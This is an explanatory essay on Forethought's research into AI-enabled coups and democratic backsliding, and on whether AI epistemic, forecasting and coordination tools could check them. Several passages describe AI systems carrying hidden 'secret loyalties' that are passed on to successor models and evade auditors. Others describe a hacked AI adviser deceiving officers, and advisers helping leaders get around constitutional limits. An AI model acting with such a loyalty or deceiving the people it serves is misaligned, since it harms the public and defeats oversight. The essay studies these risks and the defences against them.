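# Forethought on AI tools for reasoning and decision-making as a check on AI-enabled power grabs

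## What Forethought means by an AI-enabled power grab and by epistemic and decision tools

Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies how the world could prepare for very fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025 it published two long papers that treat people using AI to seize power as a separate danger from AI systems escaping human control. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published the broader one, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), on 11 March. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself, so much that decades of progress happen in years. The paper examines which hard decisions people would face in such a period and which preparations they need to make before it begins. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) on 15 April. It examines how a small group,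 or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, and what would prevent it.

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure or entrenchment of political power by one person or a small group with the help of AI. It does not require the AI to malfunction, since a system that reliably does what its owner wants could help that owner overthrow the government. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that solving it would not remove this danger.

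### Soldiers, officials and the power to refuse

Even a dictator needs people to carry rifles, process arrest warrants and keep power stations running, and any of them can work slowly, resign, leak or refuse. Mature democracies rarely face even an attempted military coup, which Forethought's coups paper attributes to soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions and expecting their comrades to do the same.

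AI that could do all this work would remove the check. Robots would replace soldiers, software would replace officials, and a general strike would lose most of its force once machines could run the economy. AI would also help a ruler stay in power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that dictators now depend on a coalition of supporters who may desert them, and that an automated army and police force would end that dependence. After a coup, the new ruler could even replace the allies who helped carry it out.

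The argument concerns AI systems far more capable than those that existed in April 2025. They would be better than the top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. The argument does not require a fully automated army, however, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

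Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar single out three risk factors. One is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or a few. In one of their scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers as tensions with a rival rise. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when they conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. This can happen even if no one was planning a coup when the military bought the robots.

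A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while it appears to serve its institution. For example, the chief executive of an AI company might replace most of the staff with obedient AI systems, then tell them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, until one generation controlled military hardware. The authors worry that auditors could miss the loyalty because the company would have better AI than they do, or would show them too little of the model and its training data. They do not claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one.

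Exclusive access means that only a few people control the AI capabilities that would help them seize power. For example, a president might reserve the strongest hacking systems for a small circle of officials. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. His advantage depends on others lacking the same capabilities. If many groups had them, they could keep one another in check.

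The three factors reinforce each other. A leader with the best AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, and a system secretly loyal to one person can give bad advice to that person's opponents.

### Coups and backsliding

A coup is a seizure of state power by a small group, usually by force or the threat of force. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Backsliding is a slower process in which a leader removes the checks on their power step by step, from within the political system. It can end in an executive coup, in which the leader removes the remaining checks.

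AI could assist either a military coup or democratic backsliding without robot soldiers. In the paper's military scenario, most officers have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A handful of plotters hack it and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups have long worked this way, often succeeding because they look inevitable. In the backsliding scenario, a head of state takes over all frontier AI development and wins elections by landslides with finely tuned messages. He prosecutes opponents selectively, then stages a cyberattack and blames a foreign power to justify emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody is in a position to resist.

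Cheap AI labour would also help backsliding in more mundane ways. Governments hold many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and a leader with a large AI workforce could use them for surveillance or selective law enforcement. Software that obeys the leader could replace the people in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

In both scenarios, the plot depends on many people believing something false, about either the state of the coup or the origin of the attack. Tools that help people find out what is true would most obviously be useful against plots like these. They would be less useful against a secretly built fleet of drones, another of the paper's scenarios, at least once the drones have been launched.

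### Tools for judging what is true

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay on threats to humanity's survival and long-term prospects, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt sort helpful uses of AI by function. Epistemic applications help people see challenges coming and work out how to respond. Coordination-enabling applications help groups reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Risk-targeted applications address a specific danger, for example by automating research on AI safety or monitoring for new pathogens.

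Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include decision tools among epistemic tools rather than giving them their own category. The distinction is still useful. An epistemic tool helps someone judge what is true, while a decision tool helps a person or an institution choose well. Some tools, such as forecasts and briefings, do some of both.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a later series of articles that describes the tools most fully. The articles propose tools and give rough designs for them, though several build on things that already work. The instalment on shared knowledge, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), starts from community notes, the feature of the social network X that attaches a correction or some context to a post when readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. "Community notes for everything" would extend this to the whole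 web. One AI system would draft a note and another would predict whether a broad range of readers would find it useful, so that the note could appear before the claim had spread. Readers' actual reactions would then be used to check the predictions. Forethought roughly estimates that this would cost 1 to 10 cents for a tweet, which is little for a post with thousands of readers.

Rhetoric highlighting marks loaded language, selective quotation and sources that do not support the sentence citing them. Checking every sentence in an hour's reading might take 3 million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill, which would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds of dollars at late-2025 prices. Forethought therefore expects the first users to be people whose reading has high stakes, such as legislative staff, journalists and peer reviewers.

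Reliability tracking software collects a politician's or pundit's past statements, sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and checks each against primary sources or later events. It shows the user the speaker's track record, which may be good on one subject and poor on another. Epistemic virtue evals test AI systems themselves. One of these, the flip test, swaps the company or ideology named in an otherwise identical question and checks whether the answer changes. Others measure flattery, or whether a model's stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out to be true.

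Provenance tracing is the most ambitious of the five. To see how it would work, suppose a minister announces that the security services have proved that a foreign government was responsible for last week's attack on the electricity grid, and asks parliament for emergency powers. By evening, eight news sites carry the story.

1. The software breaks the statement into its smallest claims: an attack took place, a foreign government carried it out, the security services have proof. It tags each as new or repeated, and as a matter of fact or of opinion.
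2. It follows the citations backwards. Four of the sites cite a news agency, and the agency cites a ministry briefing. The other four name no source, and the software infers that they probably drew on the agency too.
3. It scores every link in the chain. It looks for circular citation (the ministry's press release turns out to quote one of the eight sites) and marks down sources with a stake in the answer, as a ministry seeking new powers has.
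4. A public database stores the assessment, and other people can endorse or dispute particular links.
5. A reader who taps on the claim gets a one-screen digest. Several independent sources, the grid operator among them, confirm the attack. The attribution rests on one unpublished assessment, and the ministry is the only source that describes it.

The reader now knows that the eight headlines all rest on one source with a stake in the matter, which is useful to know before a vote on emergency powers. This doesn't show that the minister is lying, since the assessment may exist and may be right.

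Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to such a system, but it does expect some difficulties. AI errors could pile up when each step builds on the one before. People would have to trust the credibility scores, which depend partly on judgement, while records of who cited whom are largely factual. The system also makes most sense at a large scale, so it is hard to start.

Few readers would ever tap on the claim, but Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from speakers, who have less to gain from bluffing when they know somebody will check. It calls the result a "high-honesty equilibrium", a state of society in which being honest is generally to people's advantage, so they stay honest. One advantage it lists is that unscrupulous actors would find it harder to concentrate power by manipulating what others believe.

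### Tools for deciding and for acting together

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness adds three tools for people who have to plan. One of them, "ambient superforecasting", is named after superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. A user might ask, "Will the government postpone the election?" The system turns this into precise questions with definite answers, looks up how often similar events have happened, searches for current information and returns a probability with an explanation. In February 2026, Forethought rated AI forecasters as comparable to strong human ones.

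Scenario planning explores what might happen if someone took a given step. AI models play the main actors, another model acts as referee, and the system runs the scenario hundreds of times to find where outcomes diverge. Scenario planning is harder to trust than forecasting because nobody can check a scenario about 2030, for example, until that year. Automated open-source investigation examines current events. A user clicks on a reported action and sees the likely incentives behind it, with the public evidence for each explanation. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users of all three.

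Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on "angels-on-the-shoulder" describes five personal decision tools. Deep briefing, which matters most for public office, does the work of a chief of staff. It asks about the decision, reads the relevant documents, maps who has a stake and how much power they hold, tests the options for weak points, and writes a brief that gives a confidence level for each part. A "guardian angel" runs in the background and warns its user when they are about to do something regrettable, such as sending a furious email. The other three are a coach for reflection, tailored lessons, and content feeds designed to show people what they will later be glad to have read.

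All of these tools count as successful if the user approves after careful thought, but Forethought concedes that people can wholeheartedly endorse decisions that are bad for the world. It also suspects that the people who would gain most from a reflective coach, particularly decision-makers in governments and AI companies, may be the least willing to try one.

Coordination tools serve groups. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI mediator that interviews 3 to 300 people separately, maps where they agree, and proposes statements until it finds one with broad support. Other tools negotiate for each party, settle disputes cheaply, introduce people with shared aims, or check that the other side is keeping a deal without exposing that side's secrets. Two more are directly relevant to backsliding. With "structured transparency", an oversight body uses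 AI to compare an institution's public claims with its internal records without a human having to read most of the records. "Charter tech" checks a constitution or set of rules for loopholes and suggests safer wording. Forethought acknowledges the risk that a clique could also use several of these tools.

### Rules for AI and audits of AI

Two other defences against power grabs also involve AI, and readers could easily mistake them for epistemic or decision tools. One is the model spec, a document that sets out how an AI system should behave and that its developers train it to follow. A spec might require a system to refuse any request to insert a secret loyalty into its successor. Deciding what a spec should say is hard. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, where the spec must settle how sure the AI should be that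 the two conflict before it refuses an order. They list this work separately from building reasoning tools. A spec can stop a coup that the public knows nothing about, because the AI refuses to take part, whereas an epistemic tool leaves the plotter's AI systems unchanged and works by informing people such as voters, judges and generals.

The other is the alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. Forethought wants auditors to have full access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code behind them. AI can help with the search, but the aim is to expose a faulty or treacherous system. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt class automated safety research of this sort as risk-targeted.

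The distinction between epistemic tools and audits for secret loyalties is least clear for epistemic virtue evals, since a flip test can show that a model favours its maker, which is close to a loyalty. But a flip test measures only a model's answers, and Forethought warns that a developer could deliberately train a model to seem well behaved while a secret loyalty stays in place. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty. The tools also depend on the audits, because a briefing assistant built on a secretly loyal model could mislead the officials who relied on it to warn them.

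## Where the two 2025 papers place these tools among other defences

Neither 2025 paper scores its proposals, so the rank of epistemic and decision tools can only be inferred loosely from where they appear in each paper, what they are expected to achieve, and how much attention they get compared with other measures. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the tools as an important preparation, but mostly for reasons unrelated to coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write specifically about coups and leave the tools out of their main recommendations.

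### Six preparations for an intelligence explosion

Near the start of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list six things people can do now. The first is to prevent extreme concentrations of power that would be hard to reverse, for example by keeping data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and by making sure that many parties continue to have access to frontier AI. The second is to make it more likely that the politicians and company heads with the most power over AI are responsible and competent. The third is to have AI tools for collective decision-making, including tools for epistemics, deal-making and advice, in wide use by the time an intelligence explosion is under way. The other three are to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI, design institutions early for new problems such as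 property claims in space, and raise awareness.

The tools come third in a list of examples, but nothing in the paper states that the order means anything. The list does treat building these tools and preventing concentrated power as separate tasks. Its examples of the latter concern who hosts the chips and who can use the best models, and a claim checker changes neither.

The paper gives better evidence of priority later, where MacAskill and Moorhouse call general improvements to decision-making "especially promising" because better decisions would help with many "grand challenges" at once. This is their term for developments whose handling could significantly change how well the future goes, such as new weapons, AI takeover, concentration of power and the treatment of digital minds. Better decisions would also help with challenges that nobody has foreseen, which are hard to prepare for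 in any other way. They point out that someone in 1925 could not have predicted many of the main problems of the following century.

This argument is based on how many challenges the tools could help with, and is little evidence of how well they would prevent coups. As an invented example, suppose one measure lowers the risk from each of ten equally serious challenges, including a coup, by two percentage points, while another lowers only the risk of a coup, by ten points. The first measure does twice as much good overall but only a fifth as much against coups. Someone could therefore consistently put decision-making tools near the top of a general list and near the bottom of a list of coup defences.

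The praise also covers much more than tools. Under the same heading, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss model specs, letting civil servants use the best AI, spreading awareness, empowering responsible decision-makers and slowing the intelligence explosion. They connect some of these directly to the abuse of power. For example, a good model spec could make an AI refuse to help with an extreme bid for power even when the bid is legal. In their paragraph on reasoning tools, they mention claim checkers, forecasters, policy advisers and tutors for politicians, but they don't directly connect these to the abuse of power.

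Forethought's survey of challenges connects these tools to concentration of power only indirectly. It says that improving AI's effect on reasoning would help people make progress on most of the other challenges, one of which is concentration of power, but it doesn't explain how. The most concrete evidence it cites is an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. This suggests that AI can correct some false beliefs, but leaves open whether correcting them would stop anyone from seizing power.

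### Three classes of defence against coups

Forethought's coups paper sorts its proposals into three classes and assigns work in each to AI developers, governments and independent actors.

One class of defence is rules for the legitimate use of AI, written into model specs and into contracts between AI companies and governments. Under these rules, AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around an AI company's security. No single official should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and several independent companies should supply that AI. Government AI systems should not serve partisan interests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are unsure which exact rules would work best. They also warn that overly cautious rules would reduce productivity, giving a power-seeking leader an excuse to drop them.

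Technical measures enforce the rules. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them. They also keep logs for later review, because some misuse is visible only across many sessions and may resemble legal activity such as lobbying. Auditors check models for secret loyalties. Security has to hold even against a company's most senior executives, so suggested measures include dividing development between teams and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model to reveal later tampering. A team of testers tries to defeat all these protections in combination.

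The remaining class of defences is meant to give several actors the power to prevent a coup. AI companies would disclose more, share their capabilities with outsiders and spread authority over important decisions, for example through strong independent boards. Governments would avoid merging frontier AI development into a single project unless other risks required it, and would build checks into any such project.

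The paper's summary condenses its proposals into six recommendations for developers and four for governments. None of the ten proposes AI tools to help people reason or decide. This is unsurprising, because the paper's three risk factors concern whom AI obeys and who has access to it, and the recommendations address those problems directly.

### The nearest measures to epistemic and decision tools

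Some of the detailed proposals come close, however, most obviously transparency. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to share what their models can do, who is using them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Where publication would be dangerous, the information should still go to a significant number of employees, officials, expert bodies and legislators from all major parties. The aim is for more people to notice a danger and intervene, which is also how an epistemic tool would help. Transparency supplies the facts that an epistemic tool helps people find and weigh. The two would work best together, since software that traces claims to their sources cannot trace records that nobody has released.

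The paper also proposes "AI whistleblowing", in which an AI system alerts independent outsiders when someone asks it to help with a coup. This could give judges or legislators the information they need in time to act on it. But it depends on the plotter using a system that still has this safeguard, so it belongs with the rules for AI behaviour as much as with transparency.

The closest match is the proposal on strategy capabilities, which covers AI that could do the work of lawyers, civil servants, campaign managers and think-tank researchers, and AI that surpasses people at strategy, forecasting and persuasion. It recommends making these capabilities public wherever possible. If that would cause too much harm, the developer should give trusted outsiders the same level of access as the head of state and its own executives. These outsiders could include auditors, journalists, academics, foreign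 officials and members of several political parties. If even this is impossible, the outsiders should at least be able to monitor how insiders use the system.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to share superhuman forecasters and strategy advisers with groups such as opposition parties. These are epistemic and decision tools, but the main purpose of sharing them is to stop anyone from gaining an overwhelming advantage. The argument would hold even if the tools made nobody wiser, as long as they cancelled out the front-runner's lead. Sharing access may not be enough, though, because people with the same model may have very different amounts of computing power to run it, and the best results may require a great deal. In that case, the three would add stricter rules on use. They would also give priority to defensive uses, including asking the AI how to reduce the risk of a coup.

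Finally, they want model specs to require AI systems to be truthful and not to mislead the people they talk to. Specs should contain no instructions to influence those people subtly, and anyone who interacts with a system should be able to read its spec. Like audits, these requirements would protect the users of epistemic tools from whoever controls the underlying model.

| | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Forethought's coups paper |
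|---|---|---|
| Subject | The many challenges of very fast AI progress | Small groups using AI to seize a state |
| Main measures against concentrated power | Chips and data centres spread across democracies; wide access to frontier AI | Rules for using AI, technical enforcement, several actors able to intervene |
| Place of epistemic and decision tools | One of six listed preparations | Absent from the ten headline recommendations |
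| Reason for building or sharing them | They help with many challenges, including unforeseen ones | Sharing strategy and forecasting AI denies one actor a large advantage |
| Stated link to power grabs | Indirect, through better decisions in general | Direct, but through a balance of capabilities |

### Defences that a leader could remove

The people best placed to stage an AI-enabled coup are often those who could disable the safeguards against it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the defences they propose, but give several reasons to expect these defences to reduce the risk anyway.

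Many potential plotters may be opportunists. A chief executive who would never spend years planning a coup might still be tempted if a single instruction to an obedient AI workforce were enough to seize power. Forethought suggests that safeguards that remove such easy chances could prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could get past them. How much this helps depends on how many would-be plotters are opportunists, which is hard to know.

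Other powerful people may also resist the removal of safeguards. A government cannot change an AI company's terms of service on its own, and a leader who abolishes transparency or shared authority takes something away from others, who may be strong enough together to stop it. An executive will also struggle to justify dropping a security measure that barely slows down researchers.

The authors don't apply this reasoning to epistemic tools, but it fits some of them well. A president could cancel a ministry's contract for a forecasting system, but would find it much harder to take claim-checking software away from every newspaper, court and opposition party that runs its own copy. Tools that only the executive branch uses don't have this protection.

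The most general reason concerns what philosophers call a veil of ignorance, where people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold under them. While nobody knows who will be able to seize power, even today's leaders have an interest in ensuring that nobody can. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an agreement between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They expect each country to prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, though the two are worth the same on average. A fifth of an enormously larger economy could presumably buy most of what a country wants, while losing could leave it with nothing.

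The agreement has to come early, because a country that has already won has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same logic within countries. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take over the government, but people who later expect great power from AI will fight such limits. Good forecasting tools might also shorten the time in which such agreement is possible, by showing the likely winners their position sooner. Neither paper considers this possibility, but it is some reason to settle the rules before such forecasts become reliable.

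### Differences of emphasis in later work

Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups paper, gave epistemic tools a much more prominent place eight months later, when Qureshi interviewed her on 18 December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling major problems. She discussed three routes to extreme concentration of power: deliberate power grabs, growing inequality of wealth, and the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening. She stressed that she was very uncertain which to prioritise, but said she would choose "the epistemic stuff" if she had to pick one area. She made a more direct case for epistemic tools in a note in April 2026.

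Her reason in the interview was again that epistemic work helps with a broad range of problems caused by AI, including power grabs and economic routes to power. She also suspects that power grabs often come at the end of a long, messy process. By then the organisation seizing power might be a new combination of people and AI, and plans to protect today's US government from a coup might no longer apply. Better understanding would help at earlier stages, when there may be more chance to change course.

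Hadshar also worried that narrowly targeted defences may only change who is likely to seize power. Audits for secret loyalties make a coup by an AI company harder, but could also weaken companies as a check on an abusive government. Government oversight of the companies has the opposite problem. Hadshar acknowledged that epistemic tools can have bad uses too, so this comparison doesn't prove that they are the better defence.

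She was optimistic about AI tools for epistemics in general but less confident about specific examples, such as fact checking, forecasting and publicly available tools for courts and civil society. In Qureshi's interview she also suggested that some narrower groups may be more important checks on power than the public as a whole. She wanted people to ask how journalists and the Supreme Court will get and analyse their information in 10 or 20 years. That would favour tools built for newsrooms or courts over tools built for the general public.

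Hadshar also supported AI-enabled checks on government, including giving legislatures and courts access to excellent AI. She was enthusiastic about law-following AI, which O'Keefe et al. (2025) define as AI that is loyal to the people it works for only within the law, and so refuses to act illegally for them. The proposal closely matches the coups paper's rule that AI should obey the law.

Stefan Torges also supports law-following AI, but gives epistemic tools a smaller role. In Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, he concentrates on the military, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where outsiders can see little of what governments do. He points to South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and worries that AI replacements would not refuse. His proposals include limits on how much autonomous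 force one person can command, mandatory logs of government AI use, and software that flags suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies. He thinks progress is realistic in the United States partly because Congress must pass defence and intelligence bills every year and could attach some of these rules to them.

Torges discusses "AI for epistemics" near the end of his article. He presents it, alongside privacy technology, as a way to help citizens organise against a gradual concentration of power. He argues that takeovers usually need secrecy, so a better-informed society is harder to take over. He adds that these tools could matter a lot where checks erode slowly, but would not help against a sudden takeover with advanced military technology. He may have placed them late partly because, as he notes, the field already has active funders and builders, whom he encourages newcomers to join. He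 also wants tests of whether government AI has good epistemic habits, such as not flattering its users. This would make official advice more reliable even if citizens never used the tools.

Davidson has moved further towards studying how AI systems themselves behave. His author page, Forethought's *Tom Davidson*, lists seven pieces from 2026, four of them about how AI should behave. The latest, *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, came out on 28 October. In the abstract, in Forethought's *Our research*, he says it examines scenarios in which important aims for AI behaviour conflict. He focuses on extremely capable and autonomous systems, which he thinks could exist within ten years. He argues that how designers resolve these conflicts will affect who holds power and whether the rule of law survives.

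These differences are not an official ranking. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, a newsletter version of a paper by MacAskill and Davidson, describes work on the character of AI systems as among the most valuable things people can do today. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call developing epistemic and coordination tools a priority area in their abstract in *Our research*.

The two kinds of work also overlap. Davidson wrote a piece in April 2026 on how AI should behave when advising people on important decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse had observed a year earlier that an AI adviser could willingly help a politician pursue narrow self-interest, or it could refuse and give only advice that serves society. A briefing tool built on the more compliant adviser could help a president find a way around a constitutional limit.

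## The argument that better understanding blocks power grabs, premise by premise

Hadshar set out the direct argument for epistemic tools in a note dated 22 April, *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026). She describes it as a half-hour sketch of the "bull case" and says she deliberately leaned towards optimism because she expected others to argue the opposite. Two sceptics, Ben Stewart and John Bridge, prompted her to write it. Neither replied beneath the note, and the only commenter asked what an epistemic intervention was, so most of the serious objections have to come from the political science she cites and from her own concessions.

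Her argument rests on five premises:

1. Control of information has mattered in past coups and backsliding.
2. AI can greatly improve how well people understand events.
3. People who understand their own interests will deny a would-be autocrat a majority and embolden courts and legislatures to resist.
4. Some tools work even if only a few influential people use them.
5. Nobody needs a new law to build the tools, and they mostly fail for different reasons than defences that run through governments or AI companies.

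### Why plotters seize the radio station

On coups, Hadshar relies on Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College. His book *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the idea that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

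Suppose an army has ten commanders and a coup will succeed if six of them join. Each has an opinion of the president but cares more about avoiding a civil war and not ending up on the losing side. If all ten expect the others to join, they all join and the coup succeeds, but if they expect the others to stay in barracks, they all stay and it fails. Only their expectations of one another differ between the two cases. Similarly, in the formal model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), once a regime has survived a challenge, officers may hold back however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to hold back too.

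Plotters seize broadcasters to change these expectations. In an interview reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explains that officers must believe the coup will succeed and that everyone else believes it too. A radio announcement can create both beliefs, because each listener knows that the others heard it at the same moment. A commander who reads a tweet can't tell who else in the army has seen it, and tweets spread too slowly for an event that lasts hours. Officers also fear civil war. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says that the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of an unresolved coup, still haunts them.

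Singh's critics accept much of this but think he overstates it. Orbach (2017) objects in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that seven of the eight cases Singh studied closely come from Ghana, and that ideology has mattered more elsewhere. During a 1936 coup attempt in Japan, the army leadership was divided until the emperor, whose authority even the rebels considered divine, ordered it to crush them. Beth Rabinowitz points out in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that several coups have failed even though the plotters controlled national broadcasting. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster and CNN Türk, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's iPhone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. The Turkish case weakens Singh's claim about broadcasts but is consistent with Hadshar's argument, since the plotters failed to silence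 the other side and lost.

The failed Soviet coup of 1991 fits her argument less well. According to Orbach's summary of Singh, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's supporters used misinformation to convince the country that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers, and the plotters lost confidence and called off their attack on the parliament. By exposing this misinformation, a good claim checker might have helped the plotters. Accurate information about a coup in progress helps whichever side has more support in the army, and that may be the plotters.

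### Four routes to backsliding

On backsliding, Hadshar cites *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* (Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), which compares 15 countries and distinguishes four routes.

| Route | How it works | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative capture | A leader with a disciplined majority passes laws that weaken courts, media and opponents | India, Turkey, Hungary, Poland, Serbia, Moldova |
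| Plebiscitary override | A popular leader without a majority uses referendums to bypass the legislature | Venezuela, Ecuador |
| Executive power grab | A leader who can rely on neither acts alone, for example by decree or by closing parliament | Tunisia, Brazil, Malawi |
| Elite collusion | Politicians from rival camps share out offices and shield one another from voters and prosecutors | Indonesia, Benin, Guatemala, Nicaragua |

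Leaders often move from one route to another. When Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela, his party and its allies held about a third of the legislature's seats. He used a referendum to start writing a new constitution, won a majority in the elections that followed, and then concentrated power through the legislature.

Riedl and colleagues list disinformation, buying up media outlets and turning public broadcasters into propaganda channels among the common tactics. Researchers disagree about when in the process these tactics appear. Hadshar cites one team that found that freedom of expression and civil society usually suffer first. She also cites *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022), which puts 31 indicators in the order in which they declined during 69 episodes between 1900 and 2021. Checks by courts, legislatures and other state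 bodies generally weakened first, then media and civil society, and finally elections. In countries with long experience of democracy, however, media and civil society tended to decline early. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) finds that freedom of expression is the aspect of democracy under most pressure, with declines in 44 countries in 2025.

The order matters because epistemic tools need reliable information. While the press is still free, software can help reporters show what a new law does to the courts. Once the government controls the press and public records, the same software has little reliable material to trace.

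This history supports the claim that would-be autocrats care about controlling information. But it doesn't show how many of them would have failed if the public had understood events better, and Hadshar's argument depends most on that number.

### How much AI can improve understanding

Hadshar expects AI to make it possible for people to understand the world better than they can now, and to make both good and bad habits of reasoning more self-reinforcing. She gives no evidence for this in her note, but there is some in other sources.

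The conspiracy experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cited, with its 20% fall in belief, comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those specific reasons over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject. In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), the team found that the effect disappeared when the model had to argue without evidence, which suggests that the effect came mostly from the facts. The model is now several generations old. A larger worry is that the participants had agreed to the conversation, and a government's most committed supporters might not.

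Community notes have been tested in ordinary use. Slaughter and colleagues, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), found that attaching a note to a post on X cut its later reposts by about 46%. The reduction over the post's whole life was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. AI could plausibly narrow that gap by writing notes faster. However, the study measured what people shared, which is only a rough guide to what they believed.

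The strongest evidence concerns forecasting. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The forecasting contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

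Matching professional forecasters doesn't yet improve on the best forecasts, but it does make forecasts of professional quality available to any newspaper or opposition party that wants them. That may be enough for Hadshar's purposes. The harder problem is that contest questions have definite answers within months, while political disputes are often about what to call something. A forecaster can estimate the chance that parliament will pass a bill changing the electoral commission, but whether the bill is a reform or a power grab is a different kind of question. Riedl and colleagues observe that leaders deliberately contest it, claiming that a greater threat justifies their extra powers.

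### Majorities, courts and legislatures

Hadshar's argument centres on a thought experiment in which everyone correctly understands their own interests. A leader would then struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority for concentrating power, unless this really was in the majority's interest. Other branches of government would also grow bolder, because they respond to public opinion. If voters saw that they would benefit from a better-funded Congress, Congress would be more likely to increase its own funding. If everyone could see that an executive order was an attempt to gain power, judges would be more likely to oppose it.

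Research on backsliding supports this. Legislative capture often begins with dull changes to party bylaws or parliamentary procedure, or with huge bills that mix harmless and harmful measures, and Riedl and colleagues think ordinary citizens find it hard to recognise. Doubt about whether democracy is in danger then slows the opposition's efforts to form a coalition. Haggard, in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, likewise finds that step-by-step abuses divide and disorient opponents. Opponents have the most options in the early years, when people are also most confused about the stakes. Riedl and colleagues put the turning point at around a decade. Software that showed the combined effect of a series of procedural changes in the first year would therefore help at the best time.

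There is also evidence that public pressure can make institutions more willing to resist power grabs. In Indonesia, allies of President Joko Widodo tried to get around a court ruling that blocked his son's candidacy, but protests pushed parliament into accepting the ruling. Protests in Malawi and Moldova also emboldened courts or legislators.

But some voters support a would-be autocrat for reasons that have little to do with being misled. Turkey's governing party relied partly on disinformation to win its majorities, but *A Long Battle* (2025) also lists its record in office, a polarised electorate, an uneven playing field and clientelism, the exchange of favours for votes. A man who owes his municipal job to the party may understand his own interests well. Claim checking would not change his vote, and it would do little to change the vote of someone who knows what the president is doing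 but fears the opposition more.

Even people who agree about the danger may fail to act together. When President Kais Saied of Tunisia dismissed the prime minister and closed parliament in 2021, everyone could see what he had done. Secular parties refused to cooperate with the Islamist party Ennahda, many citizens had lost faith in the whole political class, and the army backed the president. When judges ruled against him, he ignored them. A coordination tool might conceivably have helped the parties reach a deal, but no tool could have enforced the rulings.

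Public opposition seems to offer even less protection against soldiers. The Good Authority reviewer once predicted that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed overwhelming opposition to military rule, but later accepted Singh's criticism that such surveys are a poor guide.

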